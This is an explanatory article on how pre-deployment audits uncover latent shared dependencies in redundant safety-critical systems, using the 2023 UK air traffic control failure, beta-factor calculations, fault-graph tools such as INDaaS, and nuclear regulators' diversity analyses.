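# How pre-deployment audits find latent dependencies in complex safety-critical software

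## What a latent dependency is and why redundancy can hide it

Safety-critical software runs systems such as reactor protection, flight control and air traffic control, whose failure can injure people or halt an essential service. Engineers usually install a backup with further safeguards behind it, and assume that these layers will not all fail at once. A latent dependency is a shared element or interaction that links the supposedly independent parts and has not yet become apparent. Pre-deployment audits are structured attempts to find such links before anyone depends on the system. Most of the methods come from nuclear power and aviation, though the layered safeguards around AI systems raise the same problem.

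### The UK air traffic control failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, both copies of a British flight-plan processor stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving one flight plan. The processor, FPRSA-R, belongs to NATS, which controls en-route air traffic over the UK. It extracts the UK part of each incoming route and passes it on for display to controllers. NATS's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), commissioned an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the sequence of events.

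The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it complied with the international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had routinely added extra waypoints (named points along the route). The primary processor found the waypoint where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for the exit. It discarded two candidates because they appeared only among Eurocontrol's additions and not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake, North Dakota. As a result, the program calculated that the flight left UK airspace long before entering it. It raised a critical exception, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and failed in the same way.

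Staff then had to enter flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy period. Automatic processing resumed only at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure. Part of the delay came from a second system, the message switch that feeds FPRSA-R. The switch holds a plan at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R acknowledges it, and FPRSA-R cannot acknowledge anything in maintenance mode. Each time engineers reconnected the two, the switch sent the same plan and FPRSA-R stopped again. Both systems were working as their designers intended. Engineers from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, understood the interface between them and had the plan moved to another queue, but nobody called them for the first four hours.

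The regulator's follow-up, the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025), reports that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, led to more than 1,600 flight cancellations and cost up to £100m. Nobody reported a safety incident from the failure.

### Channels, layers and common causes

A channel is one of several redundant parts that perform the same safety function, such as the primary and backup copies of FPRSA-R. A layer is one of several successive safeguards, each meant to stop what the previous one missed. If both channels failed, NATS had two further layers, a rolling store of four hours of processed flight data and then manual entry.

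These layers depended on the channels more than the four-hour figure suggests. Stored flight data goes stale as aircraft change speed, level and route, and the updates normally arrive through FPRSA-R. Once the processors stopped, staff had to spend most of their manual capacity keeping the store accurate for aircraft already in the air. Flight restrictions began at 11:00, about two and a half hours after the processors stopped. NATS found in its own investigation that its teams had different views of how much time the store would give them.

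A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels or layers from one shared cause. It is also a common-mode failure if the channels fail in the same way, as the two processors did. Water leaking into a cabinet might stop one channel's output and make its neighbour send false readings, which would be a common-cause failure but not a common-mode one. The distinction matters because a monitor that compares two channels can detect a disagreement but will miss an error that both make identically.

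A common-cause failure requires both a failure cause and a coupling factor, the property that lets one cause reach several channels. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two in digital control systems for nuclear plants. In the NATS case, the cause was missing logic together with a flight plan that exposed it. The coupling factors were the identical software and the practice of sending the backup the same message that had just stopped the primary.

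This dependency was latent because NATS knew that its two processors ran the same program but had not noticed that a single valid message could stop both. FPRSA-R had handled over 15 million flight plans since September 2018 without causing a delay. According to an addendum to the CAA review, tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 software would have kept running, because a separate check, unknown to NATS, would have sent the plan's nonsensical route for manual processing. The supplier rewrote much of the program in 2021 to support a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version left out the check. The system ran normally for the next two years, so its operating record did not reveal that the check was missing.

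### Why copies of a program fail together

Duplication works well against hardware faults because components wear out at different times. When a disk fails in one equipment room, the disk in the other room keeps working. Software does not wear out. A program fails when an operating condition, called the trigger, activates a defect already in its code. Copies of a program share every defect, so a trigger that reaches all the copies makes them all fail. NATS had given its two processors separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but this did not protect them against a fault in their common logic.

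NATS had a similar failure in December 2014, in a different system. That system ran two identical channels on the same data, with one live and the other ready to take over. The Conversation's *Air traffic control failure shows we need a better approach to programming* describes how the same input brought down the live channel and then the backup. The fault had been in the software since the 1990s, according to Computer Weekly's *NATS failure down to bug from the 90s and redundant code*. A backup can restore service when the cause of the failure does not reach it. In July 2025 a radar-related failure at NATS stopped traffic for roughly 20 minutes, as Airport Technology reported, and NATS resolved it by switching to a backup system.

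The obvious remedy is diversity, performing the same function by different means so that one defect does not disable every channel. NATS told the CAA panel that it uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. Elsewhere, it said, the main obstacle was the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second program. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic provider with diverse software for flight plans. They added that the backup existed mainly to cover hardware and interface failures. This is a fair defence of the design decision, but it also means that the backup had never offered much protection against software faults.

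A cheaper remedy is to keep the trigger from reaching the second channel. The panel thought that the system should have quarantined the offending plan. NATS replied that the program could not determine whether one plan was bad or many, and the supplier replied that no message may be lost, because later messages amend earlier ones. The supplier conceded, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the primary. The panel kept its view, which seems the stronger one, because the objections show that quarantine needs careful design but not that both processors had to stop.

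### The multiplication argument and the beta factor

The case for redundancy is usually made by multiplying failure probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to work. If their failures are independent, both channels fail on the same demand with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A third such channel would reduce the probability that all fail to one in a billion.

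The beta factor model is one of the oldest corrections. It splits a channel's total failure probability, Q, into a part that strikes the channel alone and a part that strikes every channel at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that also take out the others. The common part is then βQ and the individual part (1 − β)Q. Two channels fail together either through two separate individual failures or through one common one:

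P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is about 0.0000009 and the second is 0.00005. The total is about 5 in 100,000, some 50 times higher than the result of multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities, even though 95% of each channel's failures are independent.

| β | Probability that both channels fail on a demand | Compared with full independence |
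|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 times worse |
| 0.05 | 5.1 in 100,000 | 51 times worse |
| 0.3 | 30 in 100,000 | 300 times worse |
| 1 | 100 in 100,000 | 1,000 times worse |

The common term dominates almost from the start, and adding channels does not reduce it. Adding a third channel with the same β of 0.05 leaves the result at about 5 in 100,000. The money is better spent on lowering β or removing defects from the shared part.

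As a rough illustration, FPRSA-R failed once in some 15 million plans, which suggests a per-plan failure probability of about one in 15 million, although a single event is thin evidence for a rate. If two processors failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same plan would be one in 225 trillion, or one joint failure in tens of millions of years at the system's workload. But if the defect is in shared code and its trigger reaches both copies, β is close to 1 and the joint probability is about one in 15 million.

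For hardware, analysts can estimate β from failure records or with a scoring method that rates a system on eight attributes, including separation, testing and safety culture, and converts the scores into a β between 0.001 and 0.3. Shorthill and colleagues judged that ceiling too low for redundant components running identical software and raised it to 0.999. They also replaced the category of physical separation with one for similarity of inputs, which fits the NATS failure rather well. The value of β depends a good deal on the method used. An alternative method multiplies together scores for 19 separate defences, and it gives a β of only 0.083 for a system that scores almost as badly as possible on 18 of them and well on one.

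For new software, β is a structured judgement, not a measurement precise to two decimal places. The data remain thin. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, prepared by Idaho National Laboratory and published in June 2026, still proposes that the US nuclear regulator consider adding digital failures to its main reliability data collection. The model is also crude because it assumes that either one channel in a group fails or all of them do. Its main use to an auditor is to check calculations that multiply small failure probabilities together without explaining why the failures should be independent.

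### Kinds of dependency

The most obvious kind of dependency is shared code, as in the two FPRSA-R processors. They also shared input data, because their separate feeds delivered the same message. Channels and layers can also compete for a resource such as memory, network capacity or power. In the NATS fallback, updating aircraft in flight and entering new plans competed for the same seven data-entry terminals.

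Timing is easier to overlook. If two controllers start at the same time and each stops when its counter overflows after the same number of days, both will stop at once, even though no signal passes between them.

Requirements can couple programs that share no code. If a specification doesn't mention duplicate waypoint names, two teams working from it may both leave out the check for them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* (2016) puts errors in the requirements first among the main sources of systematic software faults, ahead of poor allowance for design limits and mistakes in the design or implementation. It also lists maintenance errors and wrong setpoints, which are dependencies through people and tools. For example, one technician who misreads a procedure can enter the same wrong alarm threshold in every channel.

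Real failures tend to combine several of these. NATS had written a guide that described the correct route logic, including the case of duplicate waypoints. Its individual steps never fully became formal requirements, the supplier missed the relevant step while coding, and both processors ran the resulting code.

### What an audit is and how it differs from testing

A pre-deployment audit systematically checks a system's independence claims through design review, analysis and testing before anyone relies on the system. An independence claim is a statement in the safety argument that one part's failure does not make another's more likely. Such a claim is usually implicit in statements like "The backup will take over if the primary stops."

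Ordinary testing feeds the system inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. NATS tested FPRSA-R extensively this way, using large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans. Since nobody can test every combination, it concentrated on whether the overall output was correct. The failure required six attributes of a flight plan to coincide, and NATS maintains that this would have been extremely difficult to predict. That is probably true of the particular plan, but an auditor doesn't need to predict it. The auditor only needs to ask what the backup would do with any message that made the primary raise an exception, and can answer that from the architecture alone.

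The supplier and the operator check their own designs, ideally using staff who did not build them, and a regulator or an outside assessor may check again. In British air traffic control, the operator notifies the CAA of significant changes and the CAA decides which to audit. It audited 22 of the 88 changes NATS reported in 2021 and 38 of 101 in 2023. It audited neither the original 2018 software nor the 2021 rewrite that lost the check, because it judged that neither was likely to introduce significant safety risks. That judgment was correct, but the CAA did not ordinarily consider the loss of airspace capacity when choosing what to audit, and the panel recommended that it should.

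An outside auditor may also ask for things that the operator would not. NATS's own investigation responded to its finding on the missing logic by recommending only that NATS continue its existing design practice, and none of the actions that followed addressed software diversity. The independent panel asked NATS to explain which of its systems have diverse software. NATS has since produced a policy on software diversity, and the CAA's *Final Status Update on CAP3193 Recommendations* (2026) records all 34 of the panel's recommendations as complete or as part of continuing practice.

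## Listing the independence claims and tracing what the channels share

An auditor starts by listing every independence claim in the safety argument, the document in which the developers explain why the system is safe enough to use. Most of these claims are implicit, so the auditor looks for words such as "backup", "redundant" and "failover", for calculations that multiply two failure probabilities, and for procedures that begin once something else has stopped.

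Most claims then need rewriting so that they can be proved false. For example, "The system has a standby processor" is too vague to check, but it can be rewritten as "Whatever stops the primary processor leaves the backup able to handle flight plans," which NATS's design would have failed. The fallback needs its own entry, such as "The stored data stays usable for four hours after both processors stop." Checking that claim means asking what keeps the data current, which depends on the processors.

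Designers sometimes claim independence for different components than an auditor would expect. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) covers a nuclear plant display system with two redundant divisions that use the same hardware and software. A failure of the controllers that regulate power to its sensors could disable both divisions. The designers had relied on two other display systems as diverse backups, so their independence claim was about those systems, not the two divisions. The analysts still recommended diversity between the divisions because operators look at this display first.

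### What each channel needs

For each claim, the auditor lists everything that each channel or layer needs in order to work. The table gives some common entries.

| What a channel needs | Where an auditor can find it | How it can stop two channels |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | Package lists, the installed program | Both channels load the same defective version |
| Clock | Time-server settings | Both reject valid messages because the time is wrong |
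| Configuration files | Deployment scripts | One mistaken edit reaches both |
| Network | Routing tables, cable plans | Two routes pass through one switch |
| Build tools | Compiler and build-server records | A faulty compiler puts the same error into different programs |
| Suppliers | Contracts and subcontracts | Two vendors rent space in the same data centre |
| Staff | Rosters, maintenance procedures | One technician makes the same mistake twice |

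If each channel has its own column, a shared dependency appears as the same entry in two columns. The list should include what a channel needs to start and recover, as well as to run. In the NATS failure, for example, the message switch mattered most when engineers tried to restart the processors.

Supporting software is easy to leave out of the trace because it performs no part of the safety function. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) describes an Amazon outage in which a bug in a data-collection agent on a single storage server disabled block storage across several availability zones, which are meant to fail separately. Applications with copies on several virtual machines went down because those machines all used the same storage service.

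### Coupling-factor checklists

Checklists help the auditor look beyond the obvious entries. For road vehicles, Part 9 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers the analysis of dependent failures. These include common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. Analysts consider coupling factors such as shared resources, shared inputs, communication between elements, identical components and common development processes. For each plausible factor, they must show that the design prevents the resulting failure or limits its effect. ISO has listed Part 9 for revision since July 2024.

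The aircraft equivalent is the common mode analysis in ARP4761A, a set of safety-assessment guidelines from the engineering body SAE International. It starts from the fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures combine into a system failure. Wherever the tree requires two failures to happen together, the analysts check whether those failures are independent in design, manufacture, installation, maintenance and environment. They include channels that fail in different ways. Separate analyses deal with equipment installed close together and with outside events such as fire. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes a tool for this kind of work, gives the example of debris from an engine burst disabling several components at once.

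Nuclear analysts use a similar list of coupling factors. Shorthill and colleagues take examples from the US regulator's guidance, including design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environmental conditions. They also point out that a coupling factor may apply to only some members of a group. Three controllers may share a maintenance procedure while only two of them share a room. Treating all three as equally coupled would hide the more exposed pair, so the auditor should record each factor separately.

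A checklist can only prompt people to consider categories its writers thought of. The scored checklist used for the beta factor estimates, for instance, contained very little about software until Shorthill and colleagues adapted it. A completed list can also give people false confidence about anything missing from it. The xSAP tool calculates the effect of the common causes an analyst defines, but treats all other faults as independent.

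Some dependencies are also hard to remove after an analyst has found them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes limits on a system's performance from hardware and software faults, which engineers can often keep from spreading by technical means. Suppose heavy fog makes a car's camera and laser scanner less reliable. Neither has a fault, so a barrier between their programs won't help. Using different kinds of sensor reduces the common influence but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

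### A worked example: two servers and one clock

Suppose a service runs on two servers, A and B, and either can keep it going alone. Each fails on a given demand with probability 0.001. Multiplying the two figures gives the safety argument's claim that the service fails once in a million demands. The inventory shows that both servers need the same time service, T, which fails with probability 0.0001. The three failures are independent.

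A fault graph shows how these failures combine. It uses the same logic as a fault tree, but one component can feed several branches. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if everything below it fails, while an OR gate passes one up if anything below it fails. At the top, an AND gate joins "A is unavailable" and "B is unavailable". Below each of these, an OR gate joins the server's own failure and the failure of T.

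A cut set is any combination of failures that brings down the service. There are five here: {T}, {A, T}, {B, T}, {A, B} and {A, B, T}. T alone is sufficient, so the three larger sets that contain it are not minimal. That leaves two minimal cut sets, {T} and {A, B}, and the safety argument included only {A, B}.

The service fails if T fails, or if T works and both servers fail:

P(service fails) = P(T) + [1 − P(T)] × P(A) × P(B)

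= 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101

That is about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times worse than the claim. The calculation treats the two possible states of the shared component separately. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) applies the same idea to larger fault trees with common components. After fixing the state of every shared part, analysts can multiply the remaining probabilities because they are independent.

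The minimal cut sets also show which changes would help:

| Change to the design | Minimal cut sets | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| None | {T}, {A, B} | 101 |
| Make each server ten times more reliable | {T}, {A, B} | 100.01 |
| Add a third server | {T}, {A, B, C} | 100.001 |
| Add an independent second time service | {T1, T2}, {A, B} | 1.01 |

The last change nearly restores the original claim, but it also adds a new claim that the two time services are independent. If both get the time from one satellite receiver, that receiver is a cut set by itself.

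The auditor should also check in what sense each server "needs" the time service. A server with a good internal clock might run for hours without it, so the OR gate would overstate the danger. But a time service that keeps running and sends out the wrong time could disable both servers at once, and a probability based only on outages would not include this failure.

### Automated tracing with INDaaS

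Drawing the graph by hand is impractical for a data centre with thousands of components, though it is easy for three. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proposed a system, INDaaS, to automate the work for cloud services. Zhai's thesis on INDaaS reports Google's estimate that close to 37% of failures in its global storage system were correlated.

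The user specifies which servers and programs to audit. INDaaS then runs three existing tools. NSDMiner infers network routes from traffic, lshw reads each machine's hardware configuration, and apt-rdepends follows the chain of packages a Linux program relies on. INDaaS converts the results into a common format and stores them in a database.

It builds the fault graph from the top down. An AND gate joins the redundant servers, and an OR gate under each server joins its network, hardware and software failures. Alternative network paths get an AND gate because all of them must fail to cut the server off, while the devices along one path get an OR gate. In Zhai's example, two servers connect through one rack switch and then through either of two core routers. Both servers also use the standard C library, libc6. The switch and the library are each a minimal cut set, and the two routers together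 form a third.

To find the minimal cut sets, INDaaS works upwards from the components. At an OR gate it keeps every set from the branches below, and at an AND gate it merges each set from one branch with each set from the other. At the top it discards any set that contains a smaller one. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so INDaaS also offers a faster method that marks components as failed or working at random, checks whether the service survives, and repeats this many times. This method can miss cut sets or return sets that are not minimal.

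INDaaS can rank the cut sets by size, with single components first. If it has failure probabilities, it can instead rank them by each cut set's probability divided by the probability that the whole service fails. In the two-server example, T would score 0.99 and the pair of servers about 0.01. Ranking by size needs less data, but it would put a cable that almost never breaks above two disks that often fail together.

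#### What the case studies found

Zhai's first case study used the layout of a real data centre. Of 190 possible pairs of racks for a two-copy service, only 27 avoided an unexpected shared network component. Someone choosing a pair at random would have had a 14% chance of getting the redundancy they expected.

The second used a small laboratory cloud with four servers. Zhai's team ran a storage service on two virtual machines for redundancy, and INDaaS ranked a single physical server first. The cloud software had automatically placed both virtual machines on that server because it chose at random among the least busy resources. An auditor reading only the service's design would have missed this shared dependency. The team moved one of the virtual machines to another server.

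Zhai, Chen and colleagues give stronger evidence in *Check before You Change*, where they tested a successor, CloudCanary, on records of more than 300 updates at a major service provider. It reported over 50 cut sets in the provider's small internal services, over 10 in its power supplies and over 30 in its network. The provider's operators had training in reliability practice, yet more than half of the cut sets were new to them. One update sent every login request to an authentication service on a single machine. Another put the primary and backup power for a critical service in the same cluster, where a failure had already caused the provider hours of downtime. In the network, CloudCanary reported that several data centres in one city shared the same bundles of fibre.

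These results show that tracing finds dependencies that competent staff have missed. They don't show how many dependencies CloudCanary itself missed, because the operators judged only what it reported. About 4% of the cut sets in the internal services were false alarms caused by errors in the collected data.

#### Running times

On a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices, INDaaS took 1,046 minutes (more than 17 hours) to find every minimal cut set. A million rounds of random sampling found 92% of them in 90 minutes. With 30,528 devices, sampling found about 90% within three hours, while Zhai and colleagues put the exact search at about 35 hours.

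Every cut set counts equally in these percentages, but one missed component that can stop the whole service may matter more than hundreds of missed combinations of three or four components. For an audit before a system first enters service, 35 hours is a short time to spend on a complete search of the graph.

CloudCanary is much faster on later audits, which matters when tracing is repeated after updates. It keeps earlier results, re-examines only the changed parts of the graph, and passes the search to a solver for logical formulas. In one test, it audited an emulated service with almost 1.2 million components within eight minutes. INDaaS took up to 5,811 minutes, about four days, on a deployment of that size.

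### Choosing how deep to trace

Every component depends on others, so the auditor needs a rule for when to stop tracing dependencies. *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (2023) leaves the level of detail in the network model to the reliability engineers. This is sensible, but the level they choose can determine whether the audit finds a dependency that the channels share.

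In *Analyzing Hardware and Software Common Cause Failures*, Pandit, Earthperson and colleagues (2023) give a small example, with invented numbers, of two processors that should shut down a reactor when a reading reaches 11 units. The reading is 10, 11 or 12 with equal probability. The first processor has the wrong threshold, 12, so it misses a reading of 11. The second has the right threshold but makes an error one time in ten. If each runs its own comparison code, both miss a necessary shutdown with probability 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.033. If both run the code with the wrong threshold, the probability is about 0.333. A diagram that shows each processor as a single box would look the same in both cases.

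For hardware, a probability target can help the auditor decide how far to trace. If the claim is one failure in a million demands, a shared component that fails once in 10,000 demands matters. One that fails once in a billion adds at most 0.1% to the total, although a thousand such components would double it. Software failure rates are seldom good enough to use this way. The safer rule is to keep tracing until the auditor finds a shared item or has positive evidence, not just an empty entry, that the two branches stay separate.

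When detail is scarce, the auditor can simplify the graph conservatively. INDaaS can treat every component beneath a server as essential, ignoring any redundancy among them. This may overstate the probability of failure but cannot understate it for the components in the graph. It also produces false alarms, such as flagging one core router as a single point of failure when a second router could take over.

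### What the inventory leaves out

Even an exact search misses dependencies that the graph leaves out. Zhai considered power supplies an important source of correlated failure but could not find a systematic way to collect the data with widely available tools, so the INDaaS prototype left them out. It also recorded which packages a program used but not how the program behaved when it ran, and many cloud outages have come from more complicated bugs. CloudCanary covered power at the provider that tested it, but it could not reason about individual configuration files.

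Automatic collection can also miss some dependencies. A tool that monitors traffic will probably miss a route that the system uses only after a failure, when a backup needs it. Shared physical locations are also hard to detect. In 2001, a fire in a Baltimore tunnel disrupted internet traffic because many fibre-optic cables ran through it, and a server's settings would not have shown that the tunnel was there.

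The model's structure can also exclude dependencies. The 2023 cloud availability method does not allow loops among fault dependencies, but real systems contain them. For example, a login service may need the network while the network's controls need the login service, so neither can restart without the other. CloudCanary's gates assume that when a shared component fails, everything relying on it fails, but a switch with a corrupted memory entry may disrupt only some of the services that rely on it.

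The auditor should therefore compare several sources, including the design documents, the installed system and interviews with the people who repair it. Disagreements between them are often more informative than any one list. The auditor should also state what the inventory covered, because a finding of no shared components means little if nobody checked the power supply. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents, similarly recommends putting a declaration of coverage beside a grade.

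### Suppliers who will not disclose

Other companies hold some of the missing information. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) describes an application provider that buys services from two suppliers, A and B, for redundancy. Both rely on a third company, C, but the provider can't find this out because their contracts are private. The example is hypothetical, but Zhai describes a storm in Dublin that took down a local power source and its backup generator, leaving both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region unavailable for many hours. A customer using both clouds there for redundancy would have lost access to both copies.

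A trusted outside auditor could collect each supplier's inventory and report only the overlap. If suppliers won't agree to that, INDaaS offers a private comparison. Each supplier encrypts and shuffles its list of components, then passes it to the next supplier, which encrypts and shuffles it again. Once every supplier has encrypted every list, a component has the same encrypted form in each list that includes it. The suppliers can then count the matches without seeing one another's original lists.

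The result is a similarity score: the number of components all the suppliers share, divided by the number of distinct components they use in total. Zhai tested this on four clouds, each running a different database. The MongoDB and CouchDB clouds scored 0.14, while the Riak and MongoDB clouds scored 0.51. With 10,000 components per supplier, the private method took less than twice as long as the open audit using random sampling.

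For a safety audit, though, a low score is weak evidence of independence, because it measures how much the component lists overlap but doesn't show what the shared components do. Suppose two suppliers each list 10,000 components and share only one. Their score is 1/19,999, or about 0.00005. If the shared component is the power feed to both sites, its failure can still bring down the whole service.

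The method also depends on suppliers using the same name for the same component and reporting honestly. A supplier that leaves items off its list appears more independent than it is. Zhai suggests having suppliers sign and keep the data they submit, so an authorised inspector can check it later.

Suppliers may be more willing to answer a narrow request than to provide the full inventory. The auditor can ask each one, in confidence, for the few items most likely to disprove the independence claim, such as the supplier's power source, building, network carrier and main subcontractors. If a supplier refuses even this, the auditor should record the claim as unsupported and reject any calculation that multiplies the suppliers' failure probabilities.

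## Assuming a common software failure and checking what still works

Even a careful auditor will probably miss some shared components. Nuclear regulators therefore also assume that every copy of a program fails at once, and ask whether the plant would stay safe. They can do this without finding the defect that would cause the failure.

If NATS had done this, the analysts would have started by assuming that both flight-plan processors had stopped, then asked how much traffic the remaining layers could handle.

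Preckshot set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1994 report *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, which engineers usually refer to by its number, NUREG/CR-6303. Older analogue protection systems could also suffer common-mode failures, but Preckshot explains that these usually came from slow processes such as corrosion or early wear. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, add that hardware failures of this kind are often spread over time, so staff have a chance to notice the first one and check the other channels. Staff may not have that chance when the channels run identical programs.

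Benner and Arndt, in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, report that NRC staff recommended treating a digital common-cause failure as possible but unlikely, and requiring plants to have a way to cope with it. In 1993 the NRC's commissioners classed it as a "beyond-design-basis" event, meaning it was too unlikely to be fully addressed in the design. Analysts may therefore use realistic assumptions about the plant instead of the pessimistic ones they use for ordinary design accidents.

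### How the analysis works

The analyst first divides the system into blocks. A block is a piece of equipment or software, such as a computer, a local network or a subroutine, whose internal failures should not spread beyond it. The analyst doesn't need to know how a block works inside, but does need good evidence that failures stay within its boundary. If a failure can cross that boundary, the analyst will count some failed equipment as working. The inventory of shared components is therefore still useful for checking the boundaries.

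Next, the analyst assumes that all identical blocks fail together. If four computers run the same program, the analyst counts their failure as a single failure, and does the same for ten safety functions that call the same voting subroutine, even if the rest of their code differs. The analyst may assume that blocks sufficiently different from the failed ones work as designed.

The analyst then goes through the events in the plant's accident analysis one at a time, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power, and assumes that each happens while the failed blocks are out of action. There is no need to add a second, unrelated accident. For each event, the analyst looks for another means of protection in what Preckshot calls the four echelons of defence:

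- the control system, which runs the plant in normal conditions
- the reactor trip system, which shuts the reactor down
- the system that starts safety equipment such as emergency cooling
- the monitors and indicators that operators use

Finally, the analyst calculates what happens to the plant. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) gives the current US limits. For events expected during a plant's life, any radiation release must not exceed 10% of the regulatory dose guidelines, and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline value, but the cooling circuit and the containment building must stay intact.

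A failed program can also act when it shouldn't. The analyst treats a false action as the start of an event and doesn't assume a separate accident at the same time. A partial failure may be worse than a total one. For example, if only one division of emergency cooling starts but the display shows success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started.

#### A worked example

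Suppose four redundant divisions run the same program to shut down a reactor, and the plant loses the water supply to its steam generators. The analyst assumes that all four divisions fail to respond. The designers have listed three other ways to shut down the reactor:

| Remaining protection | What the analyst finds | Can it count as protection? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate automatic shutdown system | It has its own sensors and logic, but its commands pass through a module running the failed program | No |
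| A shutdown button on the operators' touch screen | The screen sends its command to the failed divisions | No |
| A manual switch wired directly to the shutdown equipment | The signal enters downstream of the failed program | Yes, if operators can act in time |

Only one of the three backups would still work, and the analyst has to check that operators would know to use it. If the indicators also rely on the failed program, the operators may see a normal reading. The cheapest repair is probably to give the automatic system its own path to the shutdown equipment, which would not require rewriting the main program.

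### Kinds of diversity

A backup counts only if it is unlikely to fail from the same cause. Preckshot lists six kinds of diversity that can support a claim that it is.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | An analogue system backs up a digital one |
| Equipment | Two manufacturers supply the computers |
| Functional | One system inserts control rods and another injects a neutron-absorbing liquid |
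| Human | Separate teams design and test the two systems |
| Signal | One system responds to pressure and another to temperature |
| Software | Two programs use different algorithms |

Different kinds of diversity protect against different failures. For example, human and software diversity do not remove a gap in a shared specification, but signal diversity might help if the gap concerns only one of the measurements. An auditor should therefore ask which shared cause of failure each difference removes, instead of counting the differences.

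A later NRC report, NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), includes a method for scoring a system's diversity. The NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked this method and that an applicant should not use it as the only evidence of adequate diversity.

### The EPR reactor

In November 2009, European regulators objected to a lack of independence between echelons in the EPR, a pressurised-water reactor designed by the French company AREVA. No EPR had yet run, but Energy Daily reported that some were under construction in Finland, France and China.

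In the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, the French regulator, 2009), the British, French and Finnish regulators objected to "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the control systems and the safety systems. The safety systems have to protect the plant if the control systems fail, so the two should not fail together.

The French design also raised concern about one of its computer platforms, SPPA T2000, a conventional industrial system that ran normal operations and performed some protective functions during incidents and accidents. On 15 October 2009, ASN told EDF, the company building the French reactor at Flamanville, that it could not confirm the platform's safety. ASN asked EDF to provide more justification and to examine a different design.

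The objection had built up over about a year. The Finnish regulator first raised queries in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. In April 2009 the British regulator sent a letter, HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), which made the adequacy of the architecture a formal regulatory issue. The regulators also compared their findings in an international working group, which, according to the OECD's nuclear agency (NEA, 2020), examined the systems' independence and diversity, the quality of the digital platforms and the safety class given to each function.

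AREVA and the companies planning to operate the reactors agreed to change the architecture. The regulators expected similar solutions in the three countries but allowed for differences, such as in how each design backed up its safety systems. ASN lifted its reservations about Flamanville's control architecture after EDF did considerable further work in response to its requests.

This is good evidence that reviewers can find a dependency from a design before the system runs. It doesn't show that the original connections would have caused an accident, because no plant operated with that design. AREVA maintained in *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009) that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety. AREVA's engineers presumably knew about the connections, since they had designed them. The regulators contributed by comparing those connections with the claim that one system would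 protect the plant if the other failed.

World Nuclear News noted that changes were harder for the Finnish and French reactors, which were already at an advanced stage of construction when the review took place. Britain and the US required designers to finish all such studies before construction began.

### What the US rule requires

NRC staff now review digital systems under Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9, the 2024 guidance that contains the dose limits above. Applicants do not have to follow it, but those who depart from it must explain how their alternative meets the regulations.

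The guidance rests on a Commission policy that changed in 2023. Under the 1993 policy, if a common software failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a diverse means of performing that function or a suitable substitute. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, proposed on behalf of the NRC staff that applicants should also be able to use risk information. The Commission approved this proposal, SECY-22-0076, with edits in May 2023. The policy has four points:

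- The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the system's importance to risk justifies.
- The applicant must analyse each assumed common-cause failure using realistic accident calculations, a risk-informed approach or both.
- The assessment must show that each failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. Otherwise the plant needs a diverse means of protection.
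- The main control room must have independent and diverse displays and controls for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant can show that another approach gives a comparable level of safety.

The exception in the last point was not in Dorman's proposal. The Commission added it, giving applicants more flexibility than its staff had recommended. Dorman had argued against applying risk information there, because operators without separate displays and controls could not take over manually after a common failure.

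#### When an applicant must do the analysis

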